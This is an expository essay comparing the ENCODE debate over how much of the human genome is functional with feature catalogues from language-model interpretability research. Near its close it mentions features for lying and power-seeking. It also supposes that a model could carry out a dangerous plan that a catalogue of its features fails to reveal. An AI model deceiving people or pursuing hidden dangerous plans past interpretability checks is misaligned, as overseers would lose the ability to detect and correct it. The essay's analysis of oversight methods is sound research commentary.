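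ENCODE's definition lists only events, such as protein binding, without specifying a capacity to which they contribute. So it isn't a causal-role definition, although both sides have often described it as one. Germain and colleagues concede that, strictly speaking, the 80 per cent cannot be called functional even on Cummins's causal-role account. They propose to read ENCODE as claiming that this DNA is very likely to have a causal role in phenomena that matter to biomedical research.

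That claim is more interesting, but "phenomena that matter to biomedical research" is an open-ended list, and if the list is long enough, almost any DNA will affect something on it. The paper points out that even a useless binding site ties up a few protein molecules that might otherwise have bound somewhere important. It adds that this effect may be imperceptibly small. The claim therefore needs a threshold for how large an effect must be to count, and ENCODE didn't supply one.

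The words "very likely" also need support. Germain and colleagues say that the cases in which transcribed or bound DNA makes a difference are "beyond count", but a large number of cases can still be a small share of the genome. Even 100,000 essential transcription-factor binding regions of ENCODE's average size would cover only 1.2 per cent of it.

Medical relevance isn't a reliable sign of function either. If a mutation in junk DNA creates a binding site that switches on a nearby gene at the wrong time, the person may become ill. Doctors would then have reason to study that stretch of DNA, even though the original sequence had no function. Graur's 2015 classification describes this case as junk DNA mutating into garbage DNA.

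### Three kinds of evidence

Kellis and the other consortium members took a different position from Germain, writing that function has no universal definition and that three kinds of evidence capture different aspects of it. Geneticists alter DNA and look for consequences, evolutionary biologists look for traces of selection, and molecular biologists measure activity.

All three methods can miss functional DNA. Deleting an important sequence may have no visible effect if another sequence can take over its function, or if the effect appears only in rare cells or unusual environments. Comparisons between species reveal almost nothing about sequences found only in humans. Biochemical assays miss activity in cells that nobody has tested. The methods also conflict in some cases. Researchers have deleted highly conserved sequences without seeing any effect, and have found unconserved sequences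 that can drive gene activity in specific tissues.

Combining the three kinds of evidence makes sense once researchers have decided what they want to know, but it doesn't settle what function is. If function means a selected effect, traces of selection are direct evidence and biochemical activity is only a clue. If it means a causal role in, say, blood-cell development, the best test is to alter the DNA in blood cells, and the DNA's evolutionary history is only a clue. Unless researchers first choose a meaning, two methods may disagree simply because they measure different things.

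Other biologists have proposed definitions that are stricter than ENCODE's but don't require proof of selection. *Raising the estimate of functional human sequences*, a 2007 review, counts DNA as functional if it encodes a functional product, is needed to express such products correctly, or is needed for chromosomes to replicate and hold together. This definition can include spacers. As the title suggests, the review's authors were sympathetic to high estimates, so a biologist can argue for a largely functional genome without counting mere activity as function. *The Functional Consequences of Variation in Transcription Factor Binding* (2014) grants that function makes more sense in an evolutionary context. But because biologists have only a limited ability to detect selection, it proposes a definition of functional binding that they can apply in experiments.

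### What is verbal and what is factual

Germain and colleagues distinguish five claims that someone might be making when they say that most human DNA is functional. The table lists these claims and adds the kind of evidence that would test each one.

| Most human DNA... | Sense of "function" | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| takes part in certain biochemical events | Activity | Run assays like ENCODE's |
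| makes a significant difference to something biomedical researchers want to explain | Causal role | Alter the DNA and measure that thing |
| made a difference to our ancestors' fitness | Selected effect | Look for traces of past selection |
| makes a significant difference to survival or reproduction now | Current advantage | Compare the survival and offspring of carriers of different versions |
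| would be necessary even for an ideal engineer building a similar organism | Essential | No direct test |

On three of these claims, the two sides disagree much less than the argument over junk DNA suggests. The critics mostly accept that a large share of the genome is active, though they have technical complaints about the exact figure. Germain and colleagues call it "obviously false" that selection favoured most of our genome, and they regard variation in genome size as decisive evidence against the claim about the ideal engineer. They also accept that ENCODE's results are compatible with most DNA having no noticeable effect on fitness.

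A good part of the dispute is about what the word “function” means. In *Distinguishing between “Function” and “Effect” in Genome Biology* (2014), Doolittle, Brunet and two co-authors suggested saying that all genomic structures have effects but only some have functions. Doolittle was milder in *We simply cannot go on being so vague about ‘function’* (2018), where he allowed that there may be no absolute right or wrong about which sense to use, and that biologists could drop the word altogether. But he insisted that a finding about what DNA does can't refute a hypothesis about why it is there. The publicity around ENCODE treated such a finding as a refutation when it announced the end of junk DNA.

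The critics had originally gone further and claimed that biologists mean selected-effect function whenever they say "function", even when they delete a gene to see what happens. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this could be a claim about how biologists talk or about how they ought to talk. The second seems more important, and how they ought to talk probably depends on what they are trying to find out. A biologist who wants to know why the genome is so large needs the selected-effect sense, while one looking for the cause of a drug reaction may not.

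Researchers also disagree about the burden of proof. *Genomic indicators of gene function*, a more recent study, uses the selected-effect definition and treats junk as the null hypothesis, so researchers have to demonstrate function rather than assume it. This rule is sensible for claims that a particular sequence is functional, but it can't be used to determine how much of the genome is junk, because some functions may be undiscovered.

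The main factual disagreement is about how much of our DNA someone could delete or scramble without an effect that anyone would care about. The geneticist Chris Ponting told Germain and colleagues that it might be as much as 90 per cent, though he stressed how hard it would be to identify the rest. Germain and colleagues expected many ENCODE members to disagree, and no definition of function can settle the question.

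Some researchers defend even the claim about past selection. Mattick and Dinger argue that the case for junk DNA is circular, because biologists judge how well a sequence is conserved by comparing it with old transposable elements that they assume have no function. If many of those elements do have functions, the comparison will make other functional DNA look less conserved than it is.

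## Evidence from evolution on how much of the genome matters

Nobody can scramble a person's DNA piece by piece to see what breaks, but random mutation has been doing something similar to mammals for tens of millions of years. Where purifying selection has removed the harmful changes, the sequence has changed slowly, and biologists call this constraint. (A neural network has no ancestry of this sort, though training plays a part rather like selection's.)

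### Finding the DNA that changes slowly

*Rates and Fitness Consequences of New Mutations in Humans* (Keightley, 2012) estimates that each person is born with about 70 new mutations. Most mutations die out, and a few spread to the whole species. In DNA that does nothing, which ones spread depends only on chance, so the sequence changes at a fairly steady rate. Biologists estimate this neutral rate from DNA they expect to be useless, typically the remains of transposable elements that were already in place before the species being compared split. Then they look for DNA that has changed more slowly.

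Comparing two species is rarely enough to show which bases matter. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, put the distance between humans and mice at 0.63 changes per base in these old remains. If changes fall at random, about 53 per cent of useless bases (e^−0.63) will not have changed, so a match at a single base is very weak evidence that the base matters.

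Adding species makes a match more informative. Davydov and colleagues (2010), in *Identifying a High Fraction of the Human Genome*, compared humans with 33 other mammals. A useless base would have changed 5.83 times on average across that family tree, so the chance that it never changed drops to 0.3 per cent. They found 1.35 million slowly changing stretches, covering about 7 per cent of the genome.

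The Zoonomia project extended the comparison to 240 placental mammals. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* (2023), a preprint from the project, estimates that about 13 per cent of the genome is under some degree of constraint. But at a threshold strict enough to keep false positives to 5 per cent, the project could identify only 3.5 per cent of bases as constrained. Both figures can be right because the total can be estimated without identifying every constrained base. For example, if a useless genome would contain a million sequences of some kind and the real one contains three million, then about two million are there for a reason, even if nobody can tell which ones.

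Published estimates of the constrained share of the genome range from 3 to 15 per cent, partly because studies use stricter or looser thresholds and compare different species.

### Constraint that comes and goes

Comparing the human genome with the mouse genome can only identify sequence that has mattered in both lineages since they split. Anything that became useful later in our own ancestors will look useless. Using a closer relative would help, but so few mutations have accumulated since that split that it is hard to tell whether a sequence has changed little because of selection or by chance.

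Rands and colleagues tried to get around the problem by measuring constraint between many pairs of mammals and extrapolating. They counted insertions and deletions rather than single-base changes. In useless DNA these fall more or less at random, so their average spacing determines how often long runs without them should occur. If they come 50 bases apart on average, a run of 500 bases or more should turn up about 41 times in every million runs. If the real genomes have 1,000 per million, about 960 of those are probably there because selection removed insertions and deletions. For each surplus run, the method counts the length minus 100 bases as constrained, because the nearest harmless insertion or deletion typically lies about 50 bases beyond the important part on each side.

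Comparisons between humans and other mammals found more shared constrained sequence when the other species' DNA was more similar to human DNA. Humans shared about 69 million bases of it with the mouse, 101 million with the dog and 112 million with the rhinoceros. Simulated genomes in which the same sequences stayed constrained throughout showed no such trend.

They modelled the trend as exponential decay. If $a$ bases are under constraint in humans today, the amount still shared with a species at distance $d$ is

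$$a\,e^{-bd}$$

For constrained non-coding DNA they estimated $b$ at 2.48, so humans and mice (at $d$ = 0.63) would share about 21 per cent of it. Protein-coding sequence decays about ten times more slowly. They fitted the curve to each class of DNA and extrapolated to $d$ = 0, which gave a total of 253 million constrained bases, or 8.2 per cent of the genome (95 per cent confidence interval 7.1 to 9.2). Only 2.2 per cent of the genome has been under constraint in both humans and mice since they split.

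That interval is narrower than it should be. More than half of the 253 million bases come from extrapolating the curve beyond the researchers' comparisons with humans. They acknowledge that the method may overestimate the rate of decay, which would make the total too high, and that the interval doesn't account for this possible error. An earlier version of their method led to a figure of 10 to 15 per cent, which they now attribute largely to badly aligned genomes.

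Still, other evidence suggests that recent constraint is real. Lucas Ward and Manolis Kellis argued in 2012, from differences among living people, that selection also protects regulatory sequence that humans acquired recently. Palazzo and Gregory (2014), in *The Case for Junk DNA*, mention an estimate that such selection covers a further 4 per cent of the genome, but call it "somewhat questionable". Schrider and Kern (2015), in *Inferring Selective Constraint from Population Genomic Data Suggests Recent Regulatory Turnover*, trained a classifier on how common each variant is, since harmful variants tend to stay rare. The classifier identified many candidate sequences that had gained or lost a function in the human lineage. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* (2023) reports that regulatory elements conserved only in primates also showed signs of selection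 in a sample of 141,456 people.

These findings raise the estimate by a few percentage points, leaving it far below 80 per cent. Rands and colleagues also found that only 19 per cent of the DNA where ENCODE had detected transcription factors was under constraint. But ENCODE's marks were more common in constrained DNA than elsewhere, even in DNA whose constraint was too recent for the usual mammal-wide comparisons to detect. The marks are therefore fairly good clues to where function might be.

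### Whether the yardstick is neutral

The neutral rate comes from old transposable elements, and Mattick and Dinger call it circular to assume that these are useless.

One way to check is to compare changes in the old elements with changes within genes that leave the protein the same. Rands and colleagues found that the two accumulate at very nearly the same rate. This isn't conclusive, since a few of the changes within genes disturb splicing, but it would be odd if selection had slowed both kinds by the same amount.

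The other check, which doesn't require assuming which DNA is useless, is to sequence parents and children and count the new mutations directly. Keightley reports that the rate found this way is about half the rate researchers had inferred from supposedly neutral differences between humans and chimpanzees. If those sequences were under constraint, they would have changed more slowly than expected from the direct count, but they appear to have changed faster. The comparison is rough because it depends on when the two species split and how long a generation was, but constraint would make the mismatch larger.

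Mattick and Dinger think that methods based on insertions and deletions are also subtly circular. They have a point, because these methods assume that runs of middling length are neutral, and would miss constraint spread perfectly evenly over the genome. But known functional elements are not spread evenly. A better objection is that researchers can use only the old elements they still recognise. This excludes the ones that changed fastest, which would make the neutral rate look too low. The bias probably hides some constraint, though it should matter less between closely related species.

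Their other main argument is that regulatory DNA can change a lot and still work. Rands and colleagues agree, and give the example of two mammalian enhancers that have no counterpart outside mammals but still switch on genes in the right pattern in zebrafish neurons. A lack of similarity between distant species is therefore poor evidence that a sequence is useless. But the extrapolation to $d$ = 0 is meant to correct for this, and it still gives about 8 per cent. For the true figure to be 80 per cent, most regulatory DNA would have to tolerate nearly any mutation even over short periods, in which case its exact sequence can't matter much.

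Mattick and Dinger prefer to judge function by transcription. They point out that cells transcribe non-coding DNA in precise, cell-specific patterns, and that researchers have validated hundreds of the resulting RNAs. The precision is weaker evidence than it seems, because different cells contain different transcription factors, so even an accidental binding site would be active in some cell types and silent in others. The hundreds of validated RNAs are also not a random sample, since researchers had reasons for choosing them.

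### The onion test

A second line of evidence is the C-value paradox, the mismatch between genome size and complexity. Genome sizes vary at least 7,000-fold among animals. Palazzo and Gregory stress that large genomes aren't rare exceptions, and that all of the more than 200 salamander genomes measured are four to 35 times the size of ours.

Gregory's onion test is a check on any claim that most non-coding DNA has a function. Anyone who proposes that this DNA regulates genes, protects them from mutation or supports the chromosomes must also explain why an onion needs much more of it than a human does.

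The onion has the usual two sets of chromosomes, so its large genome can't be due to extra sets, one of the explanations Mattick and Dinger offer for large genomes. Palazzo and Gregory note that extra sets also don't account for the more than fourfold variation in genome size among the onion's relatives in the genus *Allium*. *Genomic indicators of gene function* gives an example from mammals, the closely related vizcacha rats of South America, which look and live much alike although one species has twice as much DNA as another.

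The other cause that Mattick and Dinger name, varying numbers of transposable elements, fits the evidence much better. But in naming it they concede most of what the onion test is supposed to show, since species can evidently carry huge and varying amounts of these elements without becoming more complex. They allow that genomes may carry such baggage, but reply that nobody knows how much of the human genome it makes up. They are right that the onion test can't give a percentage. Still, the test makes it hard to treat junk DNA as a strange idea that needs special proof, especially when transposable elements and their remains make up between half and two thirds of the human genome.

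Mattick and Dinger also see a broad rise in non-coding DNA with developmental complexity, and say that only a complex organism with unusually little non-coding DNA would count against their view. They know of none. As they acknowledge, this pattern is compatible with their view, but it does not prove it. The pattern also depends on ranking organisms by complexity without first looking at their genomes.

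### Mutational load

Some geneticists have tried to estimate what percentage of the genome matters from how many harmful mutations a species can tolerate. The larger that percentage, the more of each child's new mutations will be harmful.

Let $U$ be the average number of new harmful mutations per birth, and suppose that their effects multiply, so that two mutations costing 1 per cent each leave a person with 0.99 × 0.99 of full fitness. After many generations, the population's average fitness settles at

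$$e^{-U}$$

relative to a person with no harmful mutations at all. Oddly, it makes no difference how harmful the mutations are. One that kills its carrier does all its damage in a single generation. One that lowers fitness by 1 per cent does a hundredth as much damage per generation, but lasts about a hundred times as long.

A couple needs two surviving children to keep the population steady. If the loss of fitness comes through early deaths, the couple must have about $2e^U$ children for two to survive, which is about 15 when $U$ = 2 and about 44,000 when $U$ = 10.

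Both values of $U$ are plausible. *A Resolution of the Mutation Load Paradox in Humans* (Lesecque, Keightley and Eyre-Walker, 2012) puts it at two or more, and the preprint *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* (Matheson, Hernández and colleagues, 2025) uses a range of 2 to 10. But people don't have 15 children for every two they raise. *Mutation load under additive fitness effects*, which calculates 18 children from a $U$ of 2.2, concludes that something is missing from the calculation.

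In 2017 the ENCODE critic Dan Graur reversed the calculation to estimate the largest share of the genome that could be functional. He used historical data to set the most children that humans could average at 1.8 per adult, or 3.6 per couple. This limits $U$ to the natural logarithm of 1.8, about 0.6. Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020), in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, calculate the resulting limit on the functional share, $f$. A person has 6.4 billion bases, counting both copies of the genome, and each functional base has about a 5-in-a-billion chance of a harmful mutation per generation. $U$ is therefore 32$f$, so $f$ can be at most about 2 per cent.

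On these numbers, each couple would need to have about 260 billion children if 80 per cent of the genome were functional, and would still need about 28 if the figure were the 8.2 per cent that Rands and colleagues estimated. The argument therefore rules out the critics' own best estimate as well as ENCODE's, so there is good reason to suspect one of its assumptions.

Galeota-Sprung and colleagues argue that a person's fitness should be compared with that of the fittest person likely to exist, rather than someone with no harmful mutations, because people compete with others who exist. If 5 per cent of the genome is functional and each harmful mutation lowers fitness by 1 per cent in someone with two copies of it, the average person carries about 320 such mutations, with a standard deviation of about 18. The chance of carrying none is about e^−320, so no such person has ever lived or will.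 By their reckoning, the person with the fewest among a billion would be about five standard deviations below the average, with some 230 mutations.

The table gives the fitness of each yardstick, with the average person's fitness set to 1. The first two columns of results are for mutations that reduce fitness by 0.1 or 1 per cent in someone with two copies.

| Functional share | Fittest likely person (0.1% cost) | Fittest likely person (1% cost) | Mutation-free person |
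|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.15 | 1.56 | 4.95 |
| 10% | 1.22 | 1.88 | 24.45 |
| 50% | 1.56 | 4.11 | 8.9 million |
| 100% | 1.88 | 7.39 | 79 trillion |

Measured realistically, the requirement stays modest unless the mutations are fairly harmful and most of the genome is functional. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues conclude that mutational load doesn't set a low limit on how much of the genome can be functional. They still think critics were largely right to attack ENCODE's figure of 80 per cent, and they take no position on the true figure.

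Matheson and colleagues accept the new measure but think the fitness losses in this table are too small for humans. With larger losses, they find that two people would typically have differed in fitness by 15 to 40 per cent in the environments where humans evolved. Populations in their simulations mostly survived anyway, because rare beneficial mutations made up for the common harmful ones. In one run of 200,000 generations, 56,255 harmful mutations and 6,387 beneficial ones spread through the whole population, but the average beneficial mutation had about a hundred times the effect of the average harmful one.

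So a $U$ of 10 is probably survivable. On the figures above, an 80 per cent functional genome would have a $U$ of about 26, well above any value in the simulations. Mutational load still makes very high functional shares look implausible, but it no longer gives a usable estimate of the share.

It also offers less independent support for the constraint estimates than it seems to. Palazzo and Gregory infer from a $U$ of 2.1 to 10 that at most 10 per cent of the genome is functional, and note that this agrees with measurements of conservation. But Matheson and colleagues explain that Lesecque's group got the figure of 2.1 by measuring how much more slowly part of the genome evolves than the rest. The lower end of the range is therefore itself based on conservation, so its agreement with those measurements is to be expected.

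### What slow change fails to reveal

Constraint is the best of these three lines of evidence, but it can miss functions with small effects as well as recently acquired ones. In a small population, chance outweighs selection on small effects. The effective population size measures how strongly chance acts, and it is usually well below the actual number of individuals. For humans it has historically been about 10,000, according to Palazzo and Gregory, so a mutation that lowers fitness by much less than one part in 10,000 spreads or disappears almost as if it were harmless. DNA with a benefit that small could be active and still change at the neutral rate.

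DNA can also be useful regardless of its sequence, for example as a spacer. Counting insertions and deletions may detect a spacer whose length has to be exact, but no sequence comparison would detect DNA that is useful only for its bulk. The onion test is the main argument against the idea that much DNA is useful in this way.

### The 2026 assessment

The most recent systematic study, *Genomic indicators of gene function*, took up to 1,000 known genes of each of three types: protein-coding, short non-coding RNA and long non-coding RNA. For each gene, it sampled up to ten stretches of DNA of the same length from outside any known gene. It then tested how well 30 measurements could distinguish the genes from these stretches.

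It scores each measurement by finding the cut-off at which the shares of the two groups falling below it differ most. The score is that difference, so 0 means the measurement doesn't distinguish the groups and 1 means it separates them completely. Conservation across mammals scored 0.84 for protein-coding genes, and the amount of transcription scored between 0.36 and 0.82, depending on the type of gene and sample. Open chromatin and DNA methylation (small chemical tags on the DNA itself) scored between 0.12 and 0.32, about the same as counting how often each base occurs.

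The strong result for transcription doesn't justify ENCODE's total of 80 per cent. The study used the highest level of transcription in any of 211 samples, whereas ENCODE counted DNA as functional if its RNA passed a detection threshold. Many of the comparison sequences are also transcribed, but at much lower levels than known genes.

Even a score of 0.84 allows many errors when most DNA is useless. A cut-off that caught 90 per cent of genes and 6 per cent of everything else would have that score, but among 1,000 genes and 10,000 other sequences it would pick out 900 genes and 600 sequences that aren't genes. For long non-coding RNAs, conservation scored only 0.12 to 0.24. Either many of these genes have functions that evolve quickly, or biologists have been too ready to call them functional. The study leans towards stricter standards and notes that researchers have sometimes accepted a long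 non-coding RNA based on a couple of sequencing reads.

The test gives no new estimate of how much of the genome is functional. Its ratio of ten comparison sequences to one gene comes from the Zoonomia project's results and implies a constrained share of about 9 per cent, close to the 2014 figure. Because the test used parts of known genes, it provides little evidence about promoters and enhancers, where open chromatin ought to be most useful. Rands and colleagues found that open-chromatin sites contained more constrained DNA than all the other non-coding classes they examined combined.

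## Catalogues of features and circuits in language models

A language model has no family of related species to compare it with, so interpretability researchers start by recording activity, as ENCODE did. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps in reverse-engineering a network: dividing it into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. The catalogues of millions of features come mostly from the first two steps, which researchers can automate. Researchers have tested only a small fraction of the features individually.

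### How a feature gets its label

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a very small, one-layer language model.

For each feature, they then collected passages that activated it, noted its activity on each token, and asked Claude what the passages had in common. Claude's answer became the feature's label. To score the label, Claude read it alongside new passages and predicted the feature's activity on each token without seeing the true values. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activity across 540 tokens per feature, from 60 passages of nine tokens each.

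Claude predicted the activity of features much better than that of neurons. One researcher also rated samples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. But neurons are a weak baseline, because many respond to several unrelated things.

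The score also depends on which passages are in the test. Suppose a feature is active only on Arabic, but its label reads "text that isn't in the Latin alphabet". If the test passages are all in Arabic or English, this label will predict the feature's activity just as well as the correct one would. Only a passage in another non-Latin script, such as Hebrew or Korean, would reveal the mistake.

### One label in detail

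Bricken and colleagues examined one feature that seemed to respond to Arabic script. Arabic script was a convenient choice because a program can recognise its characters without anyone having to judge what a passage is about.

Arabic script made up only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active. That 81 per cent is the label's precision. Its recall is the share of all Arabic tokens on which the feature is active, which can be much lower. If the feature were active on 1,000 tokens in a million, 810 of those would be Arabic, out of 1,300 Arabic tokens in total, so the recall would be 62 per cent.

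Interpretability papers often call precision "specificity". In the sense ENCODE's critics used, the feature in the same example would have a specificity of 99.98 per cent, because it is inactive on all but 190 of the 998,700 tokens that aren't Arabic. A feature for a rare concept can have almost perfect specificity in this sense even though a fifth of its activity is on something else.

The real feature misses some Arabic. In random samples, it was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic counterpart of "the". Another Arabic feature was active in exactly those places, so the model's activations contained the information, but the label was too broad for a single feature.

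Precision also varied with activation strength. Where the feature was barely active, only 25 per cent of the tokens were Arabic, compared with 98 per cent where its activation was above 5. Even 25 per cent is nearly 200 times the share of Arabic in the training text, so the weak activations aren't pure noise, but most are on non-Arabic tokens.

This variation is one reason a feature's top examples can mislead. If someone draws 20 tokens at random from the strongest range, there is a 67 per cent chance that all of them will be Arabic. If they draw from all the tokens that activate the feature, the chance is about 1.5 per cent. So a person who reads only the top 20 will probably conclude that the feature responds only to Arabic.

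Top examples also depend on which texts researchers search. Bolukbasi and colleagues found this in 2021 with BERT, an older language model from Google, as AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts. The sentences that most activated one neuron shared a convincing pattern, but when the researchers searched a different collection of text, the neuron's top sentences were of quite another kind.

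Sampling from a feature's whole range of activation helps, and Bricken and colleagues did this for the human ratings and for half of the passages in the automated test. Another remedy is to write new text to test which of the possible labels fits. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on a misspelled variable name in Python. It was also active on the same mistake in two other programming languages, so it wasn't specific to Python. It was inactive on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it didn't detect typos in general, and it was active on division by zero, which involves no typo. The team concluded that it responds to many kinds of coding error. This is a much better label than the top examples alone could justify. However, someone has to think of each test, which is impractical for millions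 of features.

### Dictionary sizes and what the teams claimed

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features and focused on one with 4,096. They worried that their results from a one-layer model might not carry over to larger ones, though it reassured them that other researchers had found interpretable features in models with several layers. A separate group, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), published similar work in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

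In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported three much larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained all three on activations from the model's middle layer. Many of the features were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live features (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
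| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The test for a live feature is about as easy to pass as ENCODE's test for functional DNA, which required only one biochemical event in one cell type. But the team used its test to identify useless features and never claimed that the rest were functional.

OpenAI published a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 in June 2024. It acknowledged that many features activated in no clear pattern, and that a full map of a leading model might need billions or trillions of features. When the dictionary's reconstructions replaced GPT-4's own activations, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

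According to AI Frontiers, Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. That December, it still released Gemma Scope 2, a free collection of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Outside researchers can use it to test features without first paying to train a dictionary.

Some papers on features contain percentages that resemble ENCODE's but measure something else. Bricken and colleagues, for example, reported a figure of 79 per cent. Let $L$ be the model's normal prediction error, $L_0$ its error when researchers set the layer's activations to zero, and $L_{\text{SAE}}$ its error when they replace those activations with the dictionary's reconstruction. The figure is

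$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L}{L_0 - L}$$

If the error is normally 3 and rises to 4 without the layer, a score of 79 per cent means it rises only to 3.21 with the reconstruction. So the dictionary as a whole preserves most of what the layer contributes to prediction. This doesn't mean 79 per cent of its features are functional, since a different dictionary could rebuild the same activations from different features. The team advised readers to take the figure with "a significant grain of salt", partly because each further gain in the score probably requires more features than the last.

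Anthropic's researchers also stressed how much their catalogue left out. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them, even in the largest dictionary. Their rough explanation was that a dictionary with $N$ live features became more likely than not to contain a concept once the concept appeared about once in every $N$ tokens of the training text. For the largest dictionary, the threshold was about once in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of around a billion live features. They thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding every feature, and that finding them all with current methods would take more computing power than training the model had taken.

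They were also cautious about function, acknowledging in their abstract that "we lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations". They found features related to lying and to seeking power, but warned readers not to infer much from their existence, because a model can represent lies without telling any. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claimed to have shown that most of its features were functional, whereas ENCODE had in effect claimed this for the genome.

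### Activity, information and use

A catalogue entry can lead readers to believe three different things about a feature:

- The label predicts when the feature is active.
- The feature's direction carries information about the concept.
- The model uses that information.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, one that tracks how formal a text is and one that tracks how long it is. The rest of the model uses only the first. A feature that matches the second neuron would get an accurate label, "long text", and a researcher could use it to read off the length of any text. But changing the feature's value would not change the model's output, much as a protein can bind to DNA at a site where no transcription follows.

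A direction can also carry information about something other than its label. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an online assessment of the evidence for SAE features, suggests that a feature labelled "deception" might instead track formal language combined with negation. If the deceptive passages in the test are formal and full of negatives, the wrong label will still score well.

The same assessment calls it circular to support a feature's label with the feature's top examples, since the label came from them. This is a fair criticism of a page that shows a label above 20 matching passages. It applies less to a score based on new passages, because a bad label could score poorly on them. But even a perfect score would show only that the label predicts the feature's activity.

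Researchers faced the same question before sparse autoencoders became popular. According to Barez and colleagues, between 2016 and 2019 many researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to test whether a network's activations could be used to recover information such as a sentence's length or a word's grammatical category. The probes often succeeded, and researchers built up a rich catalogue of the information present in networks. Barez and colleagues warn that interpreting the presence of information still requires care. A probe can succeed just because the information was in the input and the network hasn't discarded it.

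Anthropic's researchers have been fairly clear about these distinctions. Bricken and colleagues noted that a dictionary could in theory capture patterns in the training text that play no part in how the network works. Templeton and colleagues wrote that their tests of the coding-error feature showed only that it was active in response to errors. They then changed the feature's value to see whether the model's behaviour changed. Based on such experiments, they claimed "compelling evidence" that their labels matched how the model used the features. This claim is about use, but it rests on the features they chose to study, so it doesn't extend to the millions of others.

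They also gave an example in which activity was a poor guide to importance. The prompt quotes John as saying that he wants to be alone and then asks how he feels. The team estimated how much each active feature favoured "sad" over "happy" as the next word. Let $z_i$ be a feature's activation, $d_i$ its direction, and $g$ the gradient, which gives how quickly the model's preference for "sad" changes as the activation moves in each direction. The feature's attribution is

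$$z_i\,(g \cdot d_i)$$

A strongly active feature therefore gets an attribution of zero if moving along its direction has no effect on the preference.

The two most important features were one for a desire to be alone and one for sadness, which make sense as steps towards the answer. Leaving aside the marker at the start of the text, the feature for a desire to be alone was also the most active. But the next two most active were for "be" in phrases such as "want to be" and for the word "alone", so ranking the features by activity would put both ahead of sadness.

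### Attribution graphs

In 2025 Anthropic used attribution graphs to extend this kind of calculation from single features to whole circuits. Its researchers trained transcoders to imitate one of the two main components in each layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They then built a replacement model by substituting transcoder features for that component. For a given prompt, they kept the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, and added correction terms for what the transcoders failed to reproduce.

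Most nodes in the graph are features active on a particular token. The others are the tokens of the prompt, the candidate next tokens, and the correction terms. An edge from one node to another gives the amount the first adds directly to the second's input. If a feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a later feature has a weight of 0.5, the edge has a value of 1. With the attention patterns fixed, these contributions add up, so researchers can trace each node's input back to its sources.

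The full graph is far too large to read, so researchers prune the nodes that have little influence on the output and then group related features by hand. For example, when the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the simplified graph has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, the correct answer, and a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

Anthropic reported that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers had tried, and that even the successful examples captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The one-quarter figure depends on which prompts the researchers chose and what they counted as satisfying, so it isn't an estimate of how much of the model they understand.

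An attribution graph comes closer than a list of active features to describing how a model uses its features, because each edge is a claim about what one part contributes to another. But these claims are about the replacement model, and the original model may reach the same answer differently, so researchers still have to check the graph by intervening on the original. Each graph also covers only one prompt, and the model may answer a similar question in a different way.

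### The strong feature hypothesis

The researchers' estimates of how many features they have yet to find raise the question of whether a complete catalogue is possible in principle. According to the strong feature hypothesis, a model's computation consists entirely of features, each a direction that represents one concept that humans can understand. If this is true, a large enough catalogue would describe the whole model. The weaker hypothesis that models represent many concepts as directions has much better support.

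The missing London boroughs are weak evidence that the catalogue needs more entries because, as Templeton and colleagues point out, a model could identify a borough by combining more general features. For example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together be enough to pick out New York City.

A larger dictionary can even hide such combinations by giving each one its own entry. Suppose a model has ten directions for cities and ten for months, all perpendicular. A text about Paris in April activates one of each at strength 1, so the combined activation has length √2, or about 1.41. A dictionary of 20 entries describes the text with two of them, at a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A dictionary of 100 entries can have one for each pair of city and month. Its "Paris in April" entry points along the combined activation and reconstructs it equally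 well, at a penalty of 1.41λ. Training would therefore favour the 100 combinations, although the model uses only 20 directions.

Other features may have no meaning outside the computation. A program might count how many times it has repeated a step, and the count needn't correspond to anything in its input or output. Top examples would be a poor way to identify such a feature. Even a meaning that seems obvious can depend on the task. In small models, features whose top examples look quite specific may do no more than track whether a noun is singular or plural when the sentence has a relative clause.

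A model may also do something without representing it explicitly. A chess program that searches millions of positions may choose a move because of the search as a whole, with no internal variable that represents the reason. Some researchers have hoped to check a model's safety by examining all of its features. If the strong hypothesis is false, a model could carry out a dangerous plan even though the catalogue contains no feature for it.

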